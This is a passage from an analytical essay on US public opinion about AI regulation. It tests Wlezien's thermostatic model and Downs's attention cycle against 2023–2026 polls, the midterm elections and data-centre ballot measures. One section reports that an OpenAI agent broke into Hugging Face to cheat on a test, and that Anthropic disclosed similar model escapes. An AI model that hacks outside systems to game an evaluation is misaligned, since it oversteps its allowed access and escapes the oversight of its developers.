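If R is positive, people want more of the policy. If government supplies more and P* stays the same, R falls. Over any period, the change in R equals the change in P* minus the change in P.

Wlezien tested this on US government spending because budgets provide a clear record of policy every year. Since 1973, surveys had asked Americans whether the country spent too much, too little or about the right amount on defence, big cities, education, the environment, health and welfare. He subtracted the percentage who said "too much" from the percentage who said "too little" and compared changes in the result with changes in the money Congress had approved. When Congress approved more, demand for further increases fell, both for defence and for the social programmes as a set.

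He could not observe P* directly. For defence, he used Americans' dislike of the Soviet Union as a substitute, since people who felt more threatened would probably want a stronger military. Survey answers and spending are also measured in different units, so he could test the direction of each effect but not whether R moved by exactly as much as P.

A companion claim is that politicians move policy in the direction the public wants, and follow R more closely when salience is high because voters are then more likely to punish them for ignoring it. When salience is low, R can stay high for years with little effect on policy. That would explain how Trump could loosen federal AI policy in 2025 while majorities told pollsters they wanted regulation.

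### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, 0 means no regulation of AI, 100 means the strictest possible regulation, and the public wants a level of 60.

| | Level wanted (P*) | Actual level (P) | Demand for more (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| After the government weakens its rules | 60 | 25 | 35 |
| After serious AI incidents | 70 | 25 | 45 |

R rises by 25 points, 15 because policy became weaker and 10 because the incidents made people want stricter rules. A pollster who measured only R would see the increase from 20 to 45 but not the reasons for it. R would also reach 45 if the government left its rules at 40 and incidents raised P* to 85, or if the government cut its rules to 15 and P* did not change.

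If the government then raised regulation to 55, R would fall to 15. Demand for more regulation would be lower than at the start, even though the public would want stricter rules than it did at the start. So a drop in that demand after a new law would be poor evidence that people had stopped worrying.

Comparing countries could separate the effect of the incidents from the effect of weaker policy. If a second country started from the same position and heard about the same incidents but kept its rules at 40, its R would rise from 20 to 30. The extra 15 points in the first country would then be the effect of weaker policy. This comparison works only if the incidents affect both publics equally and people in both countries know roughly what their governments have done.

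The United States and the European Union would be a natural pair for studying how policy affects public demand for AI regulation, because the EU had a binding AI Act while Trump was removing federal obstacles to AI. But an incident at an American company might frighten Americans more than Europeans. Surveys would also need to ask the same question about regulation in both places before and after policy changed. Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, reported that a Pew Research Center survey of 37 countries found a mix of concern and excitement about AI, with pessimism about jobs and inequality. A single survey like this can be used to rank countries, but not to explain why demand for regulation changed in any of them.

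American states allow another comparison, because California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and most states had nothing similar. If the thermostatic model holds for AI, demand for more rules should have risen less among Californians than among other Americans. That may not have happened, because many Californians have probably never heard of the law.

### Opinion since 2023

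The longest-running survey question on AI is Pew's, which asks how people feel about its increased use in daily life. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports that 38 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited in 2022 and 52 per cent in 2023. The share then hardly changed, at 51 per cent in 2024, 50 per cent in 2025 and 52 per cent in June 2026. Concern continued to rise among young adults, however.

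The big increase in public concern therefore came before or during the first wave of official alarm. Concern was still high when governments turned toward competition in 2024 and 2025, so they were not responding to a calmer public. Pew's figures do not contradict Downs, because his fourth stage is a loss of interest rather than a change of opinion. They are also a poor test of the thermostatic model, because people can be concerned about AI without wanting more regulation than the government provides.

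A question about regulation itself comes closer to measuring R. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66 per cent of Americans wanted more regulation of AI in October 2026, up six points from December 2025, and only 12 per cent wanted less. Subtracting the second percentage from the first, as Wlezien did with spending, gives a net demand of 54 points. If each poll had about 1,000 respondents, chance alone could produce a change of about four points, so the rise is probably real but its size is uncertain.

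A rise in the amount of regulation the public wants (P*) is a more likely explanation for the increase than weaker policy. The summer's incidents, more capable models or warnings from people in the industry may have raised P*. Between the two polls, California's frontier AI law took effect, Illinois passed a stricter one, and Trump set up voluntary federal reviews of some models. Colorado weakened its law on algorithmic discrimination, and the Justice Department challenged state laws in court, but companies training frontier models still had more duties in October than they had in December. If P* had stayed the same and people had known about these changes, demand for more regulation (R) should have fallen slightly.

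Perceptions could also explain it, because a voter who had heard about Trump's attack on state laws but not about Illinois would think policy had become weaker. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reported on a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters said the administration and Congress took the risks too lightly and wanted new regulations. That result is consistent with a large gap between P* and what voters believe P to be. Another poll in June, before the incidents, had already found that many Americans thought there was too little regulation of AI (Rice, *Poll*, 2026). Wlezien used the same wording, "too little", but a single reading cannot show a trend.

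The January 2025 revocation of Biden's executive order on AI would have been the best test of the thermostatic model, because it clearly reduced federal AI policy. Navigator's comparison can't provide that test because it starts 11 months later.

Other opinions barely changed in response to the events of 2026. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 53 per cent of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, almost the same as in March. The question concerns daily life, so respondents may not have thought a model escaping from a laboratory was relevant. In the same poll, 73 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

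### Salience

Evidence on salience is thinner. Navigator Research found that more Americans wanted the president and Congress to make AI a priority in 2026, though they still ranked it behind issues such as inflation and the economy. This suggests salience was rising from a low level. A better measure would be a repeated open question asking people to name the country's most important problem, because someone who names AI unprompted probably cares about it.

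The environment, the issue that prompted Downs's article, shows that the public can care about an issue without treating it as a priority. Resources' *Public opinion on the environment* reports that concern for the environment had become universal by the mid-1990s, yet in January 1996 only 12 per cent of Americans named air and water pollution among the problems that troubled them most, while almost four times as many named crime. Attention fell, as Downs predicted, but the environmental laws of the early 1970s remained in force. AI could follow the same path, with two-thirds of the public wanting more regulation but few people voting on it. However, much of the environmental legislation passed while attention was high, and Congress has not yet passed a law on frontier AI.

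### The alarm of September 2026

The alarm of September 2026 originated in the Hugging Face hack, which Cameron (2026) reported on 22 July in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, and in the similar escapes that Anthropic disclosed about a week later. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some evaluations while they added monitoring.

Some experts thought the word "rogue" was misleading. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, said the agent had done what OpenAI asked and had found a way to cheat. This is less dramatic than a machine rebelling, but an agent that breaks into another company to do well on a test is still out of its developer's control.

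The reaction grew much larger in September. On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that he wrote that both companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan.

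Politicians and companies responded within two days. On 9 September OpenAI emailed congressional offices urging them to pass AI safety legislation, and its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company supported global standards even if they slowed AI progress. The next day, the talks between Senators Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune became public. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that, according to people familiar with the talks, Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the senators' bill. Josh Hawley wrote to Sam Altman about a planned Senate investigation of the Hugging Face attack and gave him until 1 October to answer 16 questions.

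A simple model in which attention follows events predicts that the reaction would peak in late July, when the public learned about the hacks. Instead, it peaked almost seven weeks later, after a statement that reported no new attack. Congress normally leaves Washington in August, which may account for some of the delay. Coxon's warning also depended on the hacks, which made it easier to believe. The hacks were probably necessary for the alarm but not enough to cause it.

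Nisbet (2006) offers an explanation that covers both the hacks and the resignation. He attributes cycles of media attention to the kind of policy arena where a debate takes place, lobbying of the media by people with a stake in the issue, journalists' need for a story, and competition from other issues. A researcher who gives up his job to warn the public is a better story than a technical report about a failed test environment. OpenAI was also ready to lobby, and an election was eight weeks away.

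The start of the alarm does little to distinguish these models from Downs's cycle, since Downs also expected dramatic events to alert the public to a problem, but later events are more useful. By 28 September Congress was unlikely to pass anything on AI before the election except a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). The obstacles were limited time, Trump's opposition and disagreements among senators, and there was no sign that voters had lost interest, so the inaction is weak evidence of the decline in Downs's cycle.

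The polls suggest that the prospect of slower AI development had not yet put the public off regulation. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86 per cent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47 per cent preferred slowing down. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64 per cent of adults in a late-September poll by AP-NORC, a polling centre, thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 per cent too slowly.

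But accepting a sacrifice in a survey is much easier than making it. A real slowdown might hurt people's retirement savings or delay a medical treatment, and support could then shrink. Downs thought the public would gradually realise what sacrifices were involved, so three months is too short to reject his model.

### The votes on data centres

In November 2026 voters in ten states could directly accept or reject one downside of AI, the construction of data centres. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures that would restrict it. Opponents of data centres won all but the one in Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B, a news organisation, reported that they objected to higher utility bills, water use and air pollution.

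These votes on data centres are much better evidence of salience than a poll, because people had to turn out and their choices had consequences. But measures usually reach the ballot where opponents are already organised, so the results probably overstate national opposition. They also measure attitudes to data centres more than to AI. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may still oppose a data centre next door, and the votes can miss people who fear superintelligence but live nowhere near one.

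The same concerns dominated campaign advertising. *The AI Election* (2026), by Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against large technology companies, found adverts about holding the industry to account in 136 races for Congress and governorships. It found only two such adverts from 2020 to 2024. The adverts most often linked technology companies and data centres to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. In Alaska, for example, the Democratic Senate candidate Mary Peltola blamed data centres for rising bills. Some candidates warned about the dangers of AI or promised to protect children.

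Tech Oversight's method limits what this shows about catastrophic risk. The group searched for terms such as "data center", "big tech", "surveillance" and "kids online", but did not list "superintelligence" or "AI", so the search could have missed an advert about losing control of AI. Campaigns also choose messages that hurt their opponents, and Republicans' ties to technology companies made them easy for Democrats to attack. The group counted 125 Democratic campaigns and 28 Republican ones using messages on the topics it searched for.

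Chow (2026) concluded in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centres helped to shape important races, while super PACs that favoured the industry struggled. NBC's exit poll combined AI with data centres, so its results cannot separate the two. Electricity bills and local construction clearly moved some voters. There is no comparable evidence that fear of losing control of AI did, although many people said it worried them. Loss of control was also the lesser concern in the Quinnipiac University Poll, where 52 per cent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent about AI agents acting on their own.

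The thermostatic model helps explain why public opinion on data centres affected policy so directly. Voters knew what they were being offered, cared about the result, and could set the policy themselves, none of which is true of federal rules on testing frontier models. Downs thought that parts of an old problem could become attached to a newer one that dominates politics, and in 2026 worry about AI became attached to the cost of living. That may keep politicians interested in AI companies for longer, but a law on electricity prices would satisfy many of these voters without addressing the risk of a model escaping control.

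### What voters know and whom they follow

The thermostatic model works only if people have a reasonable idea of current policy. Wlezien expected it to work best where the media report policy clearly, and accepted that in some areas the public might not respond at all. AI policy in the United States is a mixture of state laws, voluntary agreements, lawsuits and executive orders, so no single number can summarise it the way a budget summarises defence spending. An important part of it, the White House's framework for reviewing frontier models, is secret, so voters cannot adjust their demands to it. More than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked the White House to release the framework, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain it, LaCasse reported.

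Coggins, Stimson and Baumgartner argue in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion* that the thermostatic model describes partisan issues, which make up most of what pollsters ask about, and that nonpartisan issues and long-term cultural changes need different models. In 2025 Pew found Republicans and Democrats almost equally concerned about AI. By September 2026, 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans agreed in the AP-NORC poll that AI was developing too quickly. The two polls asked different questions, so they do not prove that AI became more partisan, but Trump's dismissal of the warnings as a "hoax" gave his supporters a reason to discount them. If the parties divide over AI, the thermostatic model could become a better guide to opinion.

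Both models also understate leaders' influence. Most people learn about AI risk from company heads, researchers, journalists and politicians, so P* partly reflects what those people have been saying. Downs describes a public that becomes bored, but attention can also fall because politicians and companies stop talking about a problem. In autumn 2026 even companies that opposed strict rules in 2025 were warning about the pace of AI, and it is hard to tell how much the public was reacting to the hacks and how much to the warnings. However, voters did not simply adopt either party's position. Labow reported that 39 per cent trusted neither party to handle AI well, a larger share than trusted the Democrats or the Republicans to do better.

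The models make different predictions for 2027. If Congress passed a strict law on frontier AI, the thermostatic model predicts that demand for more regulation would then fall, even if people were as worried as before. If Congress passed nothing and voters lost interest even though AI models kept causing incidents, that would be strong evidence for Downs's model. If attention rose after each new incident and faded between them, a model based on events would do better than either, provided that each rise followed an incident and not a resignation or an election campaign.
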